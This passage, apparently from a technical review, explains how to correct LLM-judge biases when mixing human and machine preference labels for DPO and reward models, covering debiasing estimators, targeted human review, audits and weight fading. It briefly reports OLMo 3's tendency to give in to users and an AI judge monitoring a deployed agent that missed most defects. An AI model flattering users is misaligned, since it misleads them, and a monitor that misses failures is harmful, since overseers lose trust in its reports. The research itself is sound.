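Here $\bar y_H$ is the average human label, and $\bar f_M$ and $\bar f_H$ are the judge's averages on the machine pairs and the human pairs. In the example, the estimate is 58% minus $\lambda$ percentage points. Setting $\lambda = 0$ ignores the judge, and setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the original formula.

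Unlike a source weight, $\lambda$ doesn't trade bias against noise. The term in brackets compares the same judge on two samples of the same kind of pair, so its expected value is zero, and every fixed value of $\lambda$ leaves the estimate unbiased. The developer can therefore choose $\lambda$ purely to reduce noise. The best value is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(y, f)}{(1 + n/m)\,\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

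which the developer can estimate from the labels. The table works this out for the example at three levels of agreement between the judge and people. With a 13-point gap between their rates, agreement can't exceed 87%.

| Agreement | Standard error at $\lambda = 1$ | Best $\lambda$ | Standard error at best $\lambda$ | Human labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 1.6 points | 0.78 | 1.5 points | 1,080 |
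| 75% | 2.2 points | 0.50 | 1.9 points | 640 |
| 65% | 2.6 points | 0.27 | 2.1 points | 530 |

At 75% agreement, relying fully on the judge is no better than using the 500 human labels alone, and at 65% it makes the estimate worse. With the best $\lambda$, the judge helps in all three cases, but at 65% agreement 10,000 machine labels help only about as much as 30 human ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulations with 10,000 predictions, where the tuned estimate was essentially never worse than ignoring the predictions or relying on them fully.

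### Different biases on different prompts

Correcting every estimate by the judge's average bias can leave large errors in opposite directions. Suppose half the prompts are casual questions, on which the judge overstates the preference for long answers by 26 points, and half are coding questions, on which it has no bias. Subtracting 13 points everywhere gives the right overall average, but leaves the estimate 13 points too high for casual questions and 13 points too low for coding questions.

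Mozer proves that adding more human labels doesn't remove this kind of error from a comparison between groups. The remedy is to measure the bias separately in each group, which requires enough human labels in each. Mozer also warns that companies update language models without notice. If one version of a judge labels the human pairs and a later version labels the machine pairs, the developer may subtract a bias that the newer version no longer has.

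### Debiased DPO

Xia and colleagues apply the correction to the training loss in a method they call Debiased DPO. It has four steps.

1. The judge labels every human pair, so each of these pairs has a label from a person and a label from the judge.
2. For each human pair, the method computes the DPO loss with the judge's label and subtracts the loss with the person's label.
3. It multiplies each difference by a factor $v_i$, which adjusts for the possibility that different models wrote the responses in the human and machine pairs.
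4. It averages these differences to estimate how much the judge distorts the loss, and subtracts the result from the ordinary DPO loss on the machine pairs.

Writing $\ell_i^{J}$ for the loss on pair $i$ with the judge's label and $\ell_i^{P}$ for the loss with the person's, the final loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \in M} \ell_i^{J} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in H} v_i\,\big(\ell_i^{J} - \ell_i^{P}\big)$$

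The factor $v_i$ compares how likely each of the two response-writing models was to produce the pair. If the model behind the machine pairs was twice as likely as the model behind the human pairs to write each of the two responses, $v_i$ is $2 \times 2 = 4$, and the pair counts four times because it resembles the pairs that need correcting.

The bracket has a simple form. If the judge and the person agree, it is zero. If they disagree, let $d_i$ be the implied reward of the response the person chose minus that of the other response. The bracket then equals

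$$-\log\sigma(-d_i) + \log\sigma(d_i) = d_i$$

Human pairs that confirm the judge's label have no direct effect on training. Each pair on which a person overrules the judge pushes the model towards the person's choice with a constant force. With 1,000 human pairs, 20,000 machine pairs and $v_i = 1$, that force is 40 times that of a machine pair at the start of training. For a single comparison with the label rates from the example, training would settle at 57%, as the simple correction does. A model that can distinguish coding questions from casual ones can also learn a different correction for each, if the human pairs cover both.

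Because the constant force doesn't weaken as the model learns a pair, a large model could lower the loss without limit by memorising the overruled pairs. Xia and colleagues rule this out in their theory by assuming bounded rewards, and in their experiments they trained for only one pass through the data.

Their error bound concerns how much reward the trained model loses compared with the model that unlimited human labels would produce. It is a sum of three parts:

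- an error from the limited number of machine pairs, which shrinks as the developer adds more
- an error from the limited number of human pairs, which also shrinks when the judge disagrees with people less often, so that a judge with half the disagreement rate needs only half as many human pairs
- an error from misestimating $v_i$, which disappears if the developer knows that the same model wrote both sets of responses.

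More machine pairs therefore can't make up for too few human ones. In the general version of the bound, halving either sampling error takes sixteen times as many pairs; under stronger assumptions, it takes four times as many. The bound also grows as the starting model's smallest probability for any response shrinks. That probability is minute for responses of a paragraph or more, so the bound is useful for showing which factors matter but not as a practical guarantee.

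### Debiased Identity Preference Optimization

Xia and colleagues' other method, DIPO, corrects identity preference optimization, so it doesn't rely on the Bradley–Terry formula. The model in training writes a new response to each prompt, and the judge compares it with two responses from the starting model. DIPO uses these comparisons to estimate how often people would prefer the model in training to the starting model. It subtracts the judge's bias, which it estimates from the human pairs, and trains the model to raise the corrected rate without moving too far from the starting model. DIPO needs considerably more computation than Debiased DPO because the model writes new responses throughout training.

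DIPO is "doubly robust", which means that its estimate stays valid if either the judge's preference probabilities or the model of how the responses in the human pairs were produced is right. If both are somewhat wrong, the remaining bias depends on the product of the two errors, so two small errors leave little bias.

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a related method that guards against errors in the preference model and in the reference policy (the starting model).

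### Tests with deliberately biased judges

Xia and colleagues tested their methods on three tasks and gave the judge a known bias in each.

- **Film reviews.** The model continued a review with positive sentiment. The judge, a small sentiment classifier, chose whichever review came first unless their scores were far apart. It agreed with the target labels 63.0% of the time.
- **Summaries.** The model summarised forum posts. The judge, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, chose the longer summary whenever the lengths differed by more than 4.5 words. Agreement was 63.1%.
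- **Dialogue.** The model answered a single question. The same Qwen3 model favoured a response if it was much more probable under Qwen3 itself. Agreement was 67.1%.

Models supplied the target labels in these experiments, in place of people. Claude Haiku 5.5 labeled the summaries and dialogue, and a stronger sentiment classifier labeled the film reviews. The target labels covered 20% of the pairs. The table compares Debiased DPO with ordinary DPO on the mixed labels and with DPO on target labels for every pair. For film reviews, a win means beating the starting model's continuation. For the other tasks, it means beating a reference response from the dataset.

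| Task and evaluator | DPO, mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO, target labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, target classifier | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Summaries, GPT-6 Luna | 71.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Dialogue, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |
| Dialogue, GPT-6 Luna | 53.8% | 55.4% | 58.9% |

Debiased DPO closed between 28% and 55% of the gap between mixed and target labels. The margins of error are about 1 point for film reviews and summaries and 1.9 points for dialogue, so the dialogue gains could be due to chance. These margins cover only variation from the choice of test prompts, not variation between training runs, because each result comes from a single trained model.

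On summaries, Xia and colleagues varied the share of target labels within a fixed pool of 14,764 prompts.

| Share of target labels | Mixed, Haiku | Debiased, Haiku | Mixed, GPT | Debiased, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67.1% | 69.5% | 69.5% | 69.9% |
| 10% | 67.9% | 73.4% | 70.3% | 72.5% |
| 20% | 71.8% | 74.6% | 71.9% | 74.1% |
| 30% | 72.5% | 76.3% | 72.9% | 74.8% |

With 10% target labels, Debiased DPO did about as well as the mixture with 30%. At 5%, or about 740 labels, its advantage over the mixture was 2.4 points with Haiku as evaluator but only 0.4 with GPT-6 Luna, which was not used to produce the training labels.

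The adjustment for different response writers contributed little. Setting $v_i$ to 1 lowered the win rate on summaries by about half a point, which is within the margin of error. The experiments limited $v_i$ to between 0.8 and 1.25 before a final rescaling, because extreme values would let a few pairs dominate the correction.

DIPO's results were less consistent. On summaries, it raised the win rate from 65.6% to 69.8% according to Haiku but lowered it from 67.7% to 67.0% according to GPT-6 Luna. A variant called DIPO+, which adds a term computed from target labels alone, reached 75.8% and 72.2%. The added term also halves the effective penalty for drifting from the starting model, which may explain some of the improvement.

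The experiments compare debiased DPO with a baseline that mixes the labels without tuning a source weight. A developer would also want comparisons with a tuned mixture and with a model trained on the target labels alone. The target-only comparison matters because the judges were weak, agreeing with the target labels only 63% to 67% of the time. Debiased DPO has no equivalent of $\lambda$ and always applies the correction at full strength, which in the worked example gave a noisier estimate than human labels alone when agreement was 65%. The roughly 2,950 target labels for summaries might have done as well without the judge.

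### Tests on images with human labels

*Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* fills part of this gap. Its method, DeDPO, makes a similar correction for image generators, and its experiments used real human labels and included a model trained only on those labels. DeDPO applies the judge's loss to the human pairs as well as the machine pairs, so a human label that confirms the judge's still has an effect. At the start of training, a pair on which the person overrules the judge has three times the effect of an ordinary pair.

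The comparison mixture was also better than a plain pool, because its equal batches gave each of the 1,250 human pairs three times the weight of each of the 3,750 machine pairs. The table shows results for two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. The scores come from PickScore, a model trained to predict which images people prefer. The judge, Qwen2.5-VL, agreed with people on about 83% of pairs from the Pick-a-Pic dataset and 93% from HPDv2.

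| Training labels | SD 1.5, Pick-a-Pic | SDXL, Pick-a-Pic | SD 1.5, HPDv2 | SDXL, HPDv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 | 21.61 | 22.48 |
| Mixture | 21.71 | 22.61 | 21.69 | 22.52 |
| Mixture with DeDPO | 21.91 | 22.83 | 21.71 | 22.55 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 | 21.61 | 22.53 |

On Pick-a-Pic, training with the correction did about as well as training on four times as many human labels, while training on the uncorrected mixture was barely better than training on the small human set alone, or was worse. On HPDv2, where the judge was less biased, the correction added only 0.02 or 0.03 points.

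About 20 people also compared images from the corrected and uncorrected models without knowing which was which. Leaving out ties, they preferred the corrected model's images 57% of the time for visual quality and 54% overall. Its advantage in following the prompt was not statistically significant.

DeDPO also applies its correction at full strength. When the machine labels were random, it scored 21.65, better than the uncorrected mixture at 21.56 but worse than the 21.76 from human labels alone. Tuning $\lambda$ would have moved it towards zero and avoided most of that shortfall.

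The correction also works less well if the judge has learned from the human labels used to check it. Such a judge makes few errors on those pairs, so its measured bias is too small. When the image generator labelled pairs itself, DeDPO raised the score by only 0.05, compared with 0.20 for the external judge. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) addresses this problem by splitting the human labels so that it never measures a predictor's errors on examples the predictor was trained on. This method gave more precise results than training on one part of the human labels and using only the rest for the correction.

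### Correction compared with the best fixed weight

None of these experiments tested a mixture with a source weight tuned on held-out human pairs, but the averaging model suggests when each approach should work better. The table uses 500 human pairs, 10,000 machine pairs and 75% agreement, and shows how many extra human pairs the machine pairs are worth.

| Judge's bias | With the best source weight | With correction at the best $\lambda$ |
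|---|---|---|
| 13 points | 14 | 140 |
| 4 points | 150 | 145 |
| 1 point | 1,960 | 145 |

In a weighted mixture, the judge's bias limits how much the machine pairs can help. The benefit of a correction depends instead on how well the judge predicts individual human choices, and it grows in proportion to the number of human pairs. Correction is therefore better when the judge has a large bias, but weighting is far better when the judge is nearly unbiased.

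It is hard for a developer to tell which kind of judge they have. With 500 pairs at 75% agreement, the measured bias has a standard error of about 2.2 points, which is small enough to detect a bias of 13 points but too large to distinguish 1 point from 4. A developer could train one model each way and compare the two on human-labelled pairs held out of both training sets.

Correction also depends on which pairs people label and which of those labels the developer keeps. Suppose people check 500 random pairs and overturn the judge's ranking on 50 of them. If the developer keeps only those 50 corrections, the judge appears to be wrong every time, and the correction term in Debiased DPO becomes ten times too large. Reviewers therefore need to record the rankings they leave unchanged as well. If they check some kinds of pairs more often than others, the developer also needs to know how likely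 each pair was to be checked, so that it can give more weight to pairs of the kinds checked less often.

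## Sending people only the comparisons that need them

A human check changes the training data only when the person overturns the machine's label. A developer who can afford a few thousand human labels may therefore gain more from choosing which pairs people check than from choosing how to weight human and machine labels.

This approach still amounts to weighting, but with weights of 0 and 1. Let $k_i$ be 1 if the developer keeps pair $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $h_i$ be 1 if a person labels it and 0 if the judge does. With $\ell_i^P$ for the loss with the person's label and $\ell_i^J$ for the loss with the judge's, the total loss is

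$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i k_i\,\big[h_i\,\ell_i^P + (1-h_i)\,\ell_i^J\big]$$

Filtering out a pair sets $k_i$ to 0. Replacing the judge's label gives that label a weight of 0 and the person's a weight of 1. When the machine label is wrong, a low source weight only reduces its effect on training, whereas replacing it with the person's label moves the model in the right direction at full strength.

The benefit depends on how well the developer can guess where the judge is wrong. Suppose the judge mislabels a share $e$ of all pairs, people review a share $b$, and the reviewed pairs contain a share $c$ of the judge's errors. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the error rate among the pairs nobody reviews:

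$$e_{\text{left}} = e\,\frac{1-c}{1-b}$$

If the judge is wrong on 25% of pairs and people review a random 6%, the error rate among the rest stays at 25%. If every pair they review is an error, the rate falls to about 20%. Even perfect selection leaves most of the errors in place, so a small number of human labels can correct most of a poor judge's errors only if they also improve the labels on other pairs.

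### Choosing the mix in advance

In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) look for the best way to divide labelling between people and an LLM judge. They built MultiPref, a dataset of just over 10,000 pairs, each labelled by both people and GPT-4. They could then create many versions of the dataset by using the human label for some pairs and GPT-4's for the rest. The method has four steps.

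1. Train reward models on different mixes and measure each model's score on RewardBench.
2. Describe each mix by the kinds of pairs people labelled, for example how many had long prompts or two similar responses.
3. Fit a quadratic regression that predicts the score from these counts. A quadratic can represent a benefit that shrinks, or turns negative, as people label more pairs of one kind.
4. Simulate many new mixes and choose the one with the highest predicted score.

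Reward models trained on the chosen mix scored 7% to 13% higher on RewardBench than models trained on either source alone. When the reward models picked the best of several responses, the gain was 2% to 3%. According to Miranda's blog post on the method, *Hybrid preferences* (2024), human labels on about 37% of the pairs in MultiPref were enough to outperform human labels on all of them.

Human labels helped most on prompts that raised moderate safety concerns or were moderately complex. Miranda suggests that simple prompts may not need a person and that very complex ones may be as hard for people as for a model. If so, sending people the hardest prompts would waste some of their time.

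The method first needs a dataset in which people have labelled every pair, so that the regression can be fitted. It saves labels only on later datasets, and only if the same kinds of prompts still benefit from human labels. The result may not carry over to judges much stronger than GPT-4. The search also optimises a single benchmark. When Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models, improvements in RewardBench score from about 80 to above 90 did not consistently carry over to newer benchmarks.

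### Finding the judge's likely mistakes

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, look for errors in individual labels. Their method, reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback, works as follows.

1. GPT-4o labels every pair.
2. A reward model trains on these labels and then scores the same pairs. Each pair's margin is the labelled winner's lead over the loser.
3. The method sorts the pairs by margin. A high margin means that the label fits patterns the model has learned from many other pairs. A low or negative margin means that the label conflicts with those patterns, or that none of them applies.
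4. If the margin is strongly negative, the method reverses the label automatically. People label pairs from the next part of the list.
5. A new reward model trains on the human-labelled pairs and on machine pairs with higher margins, leaving out doubtful ones. The cycle then repeats.

Xu and colleagues concentrated the human labels by running these cycles on a random quarter of each dataset, then used the final reward model to label the whole dataset.

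GPT-4o's labels gave an accuracy of 74.7% on the dialogue dataset HH-RLHF and 78.8% on TL;DR, a set of forum-post summaries. When people labelled the equivalent of 6% of the full HH-RLHF dataset and 7% of TL;DR, accuracy on held-out pairs rose to 89.6% and 88.0%, respectively. The gain was 15.9 times as large on HH-RLHF and 5.3 times as large on TL;DR as with random selection using the same number of human labels.

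Correcting 6% of the labels one by one could have raised accuracy from about 75% to 81% at most. The rest of the gain on HH-RLHF must have come from reward models that applied people's corrections to similar pairs.

Xu and colleagues also used the labels for DPO. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the trained model's answers to those of the model before DPO.

| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
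|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF did better than full human labelling, which Xu and colleagues attribute to its removal of noisy and biased pairs.

Even with the right pairs chosen, it still matters how much each human label counts. In a test of the method's components, the training data contained four copies of each human-labelled pair, equivalent to giving it a weight of 4. After five rounds, accuracy on HH-RLHF was 87.7%. It was 75.8% without either the extra copies or the removal of doubtful machine pairs, almost the same as with no human labels (75.7%). Eight copies worked worse than four, and Xu and colleagues recommend starting with more copies and reducing the number as human labels accumulate.

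The accuracies near 90% are also surprisingly high, since reward models trained entirely on human labels stayed below 80% in the Google study. The reference labels in the RLTHF experiments were probably easier to predict, which would make the judge's mistakes easier to spot than in ordinary preference data.

### Screening tens of millions of pairs

For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues used human labels to clean up a much larger collection of 40 million pairs. Almost all of the pairs came from public datasets and already had labels, mostly from models.

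| Stage | Pairs | Who checked the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Seed data | 80,000 | People and judges |
| Stage 1, eight rounds | Under 1 million | People for fewer than 500,000, judges for the rest |
| Stage 2 | About 39 million | Reward models and judges |
| Final training set | 26 million | – |

In each round of stage 1, Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on judge-labelled pairs and tested it on human-verified ones. For each human-verified pair the model got wrong, they retrieved eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. They retrieved fewer for pairs it got right, and only one if it was at least 88% confident. Judges then labelled the retrieved pairs, guided by similar human-verified examples in their prompts.

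For stage 2, Liu and colleagues trained another reward model on the human-verified pairs alone. They kept a pair if its existing label agreed with this model and with either the best reward model from stage 1 or the judges. Reversing the labels of some of the remaining 14 million pairs and adding them to the training data raised the largest model's average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6.

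Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. That comes to roughly 100,000 labels, or about 0.4% of the final training set.

Several experiments measured how much the human work helped. In the first round, filtering by judges alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 points for human verification. After eight rounds, filtering without human guidance gave a score of 74.2, compared with 79.0 for the full method. When Liu and colleagues also reversed the labels that failed the checks, the score was 74.5 without human guidance and 83.0 with the full method.

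How annotators worked mattered as much as whether they were involved. From a starting score of 71.0, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses added 0.4 points, so a quick human choice helped little more than the judges' filtering. The gain rose to 1.1 points when annotators also had a language model's notes on what the user wanted, and to 3.2 when they followed a strict protocol with search engines and language models.

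Stronger judges might need less human guidance. When all the project's judges voted together, they scored 86.0 on the seven benchmarks, about the same as the best standard reward model. But most of those benchmarks' labels came from models or automatic rules, so the result is weak evidence about human taste.

Liu and colleagues also had people check random samples of the screened pairs. People agreed with 86% of the labels the screening had kept and 92% of those it had reversed. If the first figure holds for all 26 million pairs, people would disagree with about 3.6 million labels. The agreement rate alone doesn't show whether those errors are noise or bias.

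### Which uncertain pairs to choose

A pair can look uncertain because the judge lacks information about what people prefer or because people disagree. More human labels supply some of that information, but they don't reduce the disagreement. If 55% of people prefer one response, a single person's choice is weak evidence of which response is more popular.

*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates the two. The method estimates how many human labels the judge's prediction is worth, adds the labels already collected, and calculates how much information one more label is expected to add. Lail tested it on 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. Choosing which tenth of the items to label by the uncertainty that more labels could reduce, rather than by total uncertainty, removed 83% more error. However, choosing the items with the fewest labels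 did about as well, because the judge was about equally unreliable on all items. The judge's stated confidence was no guide to its accuracy, averaging above 90 out of 100 although its predictions were off by three times the unavoidable error.

Experiments that select preference pairs for labelling give mixed results. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with DPO on the models' own responses. Choosing pairs by uncertainty improved win rate little or not at all over random choice and took about 20 times as long. But Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, matched or beat fixed selection rules with as little as a sixth of the labelled data. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) also found clear gains from selecting pairs when human labels were scarce.

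Oh's and Melikidze's teams both used labels from models and trained only on the pairs they chose. When people correct a judge's labels, the pairs not chosen for correction stay in the training data, along with any labelling errors. RLTHF's comparison with random human labelling is therefore more relevant to the choice between human and machine labels.

### Errors that never reach a person

The search for suspicious labels fails when the judge and the screening model make the same mistake. In the earlier example, 70% of people prefer the short answer but the judge picks it only 10% of the time. A reward model trained on this judge's labels would score long answers about 2.2 points higher. RLTHF would accept the 90% of labels that favour the long answer and flag the 10% that favour the short one as suspicious.

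If people's choices are independent of the judge's, the method trusts 95% of the labels that people would overturn. Reviewers who see only the suspicious labels would agree with the judge 70% of the time and might conclude that it was working well.

To guard against such cases, Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of high-margin pairs, less than 0.1% of the data, before the method relies on the rest. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, that is fewer than 100 checks. Those checks would reveal a judge that was wrong about most pairs. But if the bias affected only 2% of the dataset, the sample would contain about two affected pairs.

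A second screening model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Liu and colleagues screened pairs with two older reward models. People agreed with 69% of the labels kept by one model, 72% of those kept by the other, and 71% of those kept when both were used. The model trained on human-verified pairs reached 84% agreement by itself.

Several studies from 2026 measure how many errors this kind of selection would miss. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) recorded the confidence of a cheap judge, JEV, and of GPT-6 on pairs with known answers. JEV had a confidence of at least 0.9 in 12% to 21% of its errors, and GPT-6 did in 25% to 41% of its errors. A developer who sent people only the pairs below that threshold would miss these errors. JEV's confidence was also less informative when the worse answer had a more elaborate style, which is the kind of bias that human review is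 supposed to catch.

Asking another judge would probably catch few of the missed errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared JEV's most confident errors with three other language models' verdicts on the same items. The other model gave the same wrong answer in 96% of cases, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. These judges were rating responses against written criteria, but preferences between responses show a similar pattern. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), three judges agreed with one another about 80% of the time and with people about 70%.

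In *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) recommend using a small human-labelled sample to test whether a new judge adds information before paying for more of its verdicts. On one collection of human preferences, their method kept a single judge, which was right 62.6% of the time, compared with 61.9% for a panel of seven.

A selection rule can also miss errors because it has no category for them. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a deployed AI agent that handled transactions and the judge that monitored it. The judge's alerts covered well under a quarter of the systematic problems that a full human review found. The judge had detected the missed defects in most rounds, but its scoring form had no category for them, and it filed 113 of 114 under "brand voice".

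### Random audits

Reviewers who see only suspicious pairs can't tell how many errors the other pairs contain. Suppose the judge is confident about 90% of pairs and wrong on 5% of those, and doubtful about the other 10% and wrong on 40% of those. Its overall error rate is 8.5%, and reviewing every doubtful pair would miss more than half of the errors. Reviewers would also see a 40% error rate, which would make the judge look far worse than it is.

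A random sample avoids this problem. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, divide a model's answers into groups by confidence, have people check a random sample from each, and weight each group's result by its size:

$$\hat e = \sum_j \pi_j\,\hat e_j$$

Here $\pi_j$ is group $j$'s share of all the answers and $\hat e_j$ is the error rate in its sample. The estimate is valid even if the confidence scores are badly wrong, because they only determine the groups.

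Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-5.5's answers to exam questions, 80.5% of which were right. When 200 checks were divided among groups in proportion to their size, the estimate had a typical error of 2.5 percentage points. Dividing the checks equally raised the error to 4.6 points, because small groups received too many checks. A simple random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points, so most of the benefit comes from choosing at random. Using a second model as the checker and correcting for its errors reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of 56 model combinations, even under ideal conditions.

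An audit can also help distinguish bias from noise. Suppose people check 200 random pairs and overturn ten labels, and the judge had picked the longer answer in nine of them. If people prefer long and short answers equally often and the judge's errors are random, a split this lopsided would occur only about 2% of the time. The result would give the developer good reason to send people more pairs whose answers differ greatly in length.

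Developers need to keep the audited pairs separate from the pairs they selected as suspicious, because mixing the two would distort a tuned source weight or a statistical correction.

Even a large audit can miss a problem that no single label reveals, such as OLMo 3's tendency to give in to users. Reviewers who checked its training pairs one at a time would have seen no labels to overturn, so the developers could have found the problem only by testing the trained model.

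## Whether an assigned weight survives training and steering

Under the averaging model, the finished model is a compromise between human and machine labels, and the source weights determine where that compromise falls. With a large neural network, no compromise may be necessary. If each comparison appears once, with one label, the network can fit every human pair and every machine pair, even where people and the judge have opposite preferences. The weights then affect how fast the network learns each pair, but may have little effect on the final model.

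### Why a weight can fade

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained small image networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 training images of each. They weighted the two classes at 17 different ratios, from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images a network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, this effect had disappeared. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed about a test image, while runs that differed only in their random starting point agreed 78% of the time. Reversing 5% of the training labels didn't restore the effect, because the networks could fit the wrong labels too.

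A single preference pair shows why this happens. Let $d$ be the winner's lead over the loser in implied reward, starting at zero, and suppose that no other pair affects it. Under the DPO or reward-model loss with source weight $w$, training raises the lead at a rate of $w\,\sigma(-d)$. After training time $t$, in arbitrary units, the lead satisfies

$$d + e^{d} = 1 + wt$$

| Training time | Lead at weight 1 | Lead at weight 0.2 | Ratio |
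|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 0.79 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 5.28 | 1.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 12.2 | 1.1 |

At first the weight has nearly its full fivefold effect. Later both leads keep growing but differ by a constant 1.6 points, the logarithm of 5, and by the end the model is almost certain of both labels.

In a real network the pairs share parameters, so the model can't raise every lead independently. As the leads grow, the pairs with the smallest leads dominate the loss, and training moves the model towards the solution that makes the smallest lead as large as possible. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, argue that weights don't affect that solution because a weight of 5 is equivalent to five copies of the same pair, and copying a pair doesn't change which pair has the smallest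 lead. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove for linear models that the weights change only how fast the model approaches the solution. The approach is very slow, with the remaining distance shrinking in proportion to $1/\log t$. *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) extends the result to a class of networks with more than enough parameters to fit the data. In these networks, the weights can still influence the outcome if several solutions are equally good.

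The argument requires every weight to be positive. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), a pair's weight becomes negative when its estimated flip rate exceeds 50%, which can change the result of training.

Positive weights also have a lasting effect where the model can't fit every label. Xu and colleagues show that, for linear models, the data divides into a part the model can fit, where the effect of the weights fades, and a part it can't, where the weights determine what it learns. If a person and a judge label the same comparison in opposite ways, with weights of 1 and 0.2, the model converges to an 83% probability that the person's choice is better, however long it trains. If they express the same disagreement on two different prompts, a large model can learn both labels.

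A theorem about DPO leads to a similar conclusion. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, show that if winners and losers are independent draws, the model with the lowest DPO loss is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of winning and losing responses. Source weights change both distributions. Suppose a certain response makes up 60% of winners and 40% of losers in human pairs, but 20% and 80% in machine pairs. At a machine share of 80%, the ratio is 0.28/0.72, and DPO makes the response less likely. At a share of 20%, the ratio is 0.52/0.48, and DPO makes it more likely. But if a response has only ever won, its ratio is infinite at any weight. In real datasets most responses appear once, so they have either only won or only lost.

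### Short training and penalties

Preference training usually stops long before the weights lose all their effect. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether two sentences had the same meaning. Developers normally fine-tune BERT for three or four passes over the data, but models with extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle. Xia and colleagues trained with DPO for one pass, so a source weight would probably have had a substantial effect in their experiments. But larger models may fit their data in fewer passes than BERT did.

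Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, show what the weights do in this early period. They trained a small network on four handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of the others. With equal weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40, common digits from rare ones by step 150, and the rare digits from each other only at step 183. With higher weights on the rare digits, it learned all these distinctions at a similar pace, by about step 70. In their simplified theory, the delay for rare classes grows with the square root of the imbalance. If human pairs behave like a rare class, a model trained on 20 machine pairs for each human pair would take about 4.5 times as long to learn distinctions found only in the human pairs. Stopping early without giving those pairs extra weight could therefore leave people's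 corrections largely unlearned.

Penalising large leads can also preserve the effect of the weights. In the one-pair example, adding $\tfrac{c}{2}d^2$ to the loss makes the lead settle where $w\,\sigma(-d) = c\,d$. With a weak penalty of $c = 0.001$, the leads at weights of 1 and 0.2 are 5.2 and 3.9 points. With $c = 0.1$ they are 1.6 and 0.7, so the weight has a much larger proportional effect, but the model is only 84% sure of a label at full weight. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) concludes that the same is true of networks, where the penalty must be strong enough to make the model fit its training data noticeably worse. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, a penalty on large parameters (L2 regularisation) partly restored the effect of the weights, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training,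 did not.

DPO's drift setting, $\beta$, does not provide such a penalty when each comparison has only one label. It changes how far the model's probabilities must move to produce a given lead, but the loss still falls as the lead grows. In the older procedure, the drift penalty applies when the language model trains against the reward model, which is too late to prevent the weights from fading in the reward model.

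Weights also lose their effect under IPO's squared loss if the model can reach the target lead on every pair, because it will then do so at any positive weight. Zhai and colleagues prove that linear models and very wide networks trained to zero squared loss make almost the same predictions with or without weights.

Changing the loss can help preserve a weight's effect. Wang and colleagues replace the logistic loss with one that falls more slowly at large leads, for example in proportion to $1/d$. In the one-pair example, a fivefold weight then keeps the lead about 1.7 times as large, the cube root of 5. On image data, their loss improved test accuracy by up to 9% over weighted cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. They did not test it on preference pairs.

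No published test appears to vary the source weight in a reward model or DPO run and follow the effect until the model has fitted its data. In *Plug-and-Play Training Framework for Preference Optimization* (2024), weighting the training data for DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model kept the reward above zero, whereas it hovered around zero without weights. Weights can therefore matter in DPO, but the experiment doesn't compare human and machine pairs, because most of the preferred answers came from the model itself. In SSPO, changing the relative weight of the machine labels ninefold moved the win rate by less than two points. The weight may have had little effect on the model, or the model may have learned much the same thing from both kinds of label.

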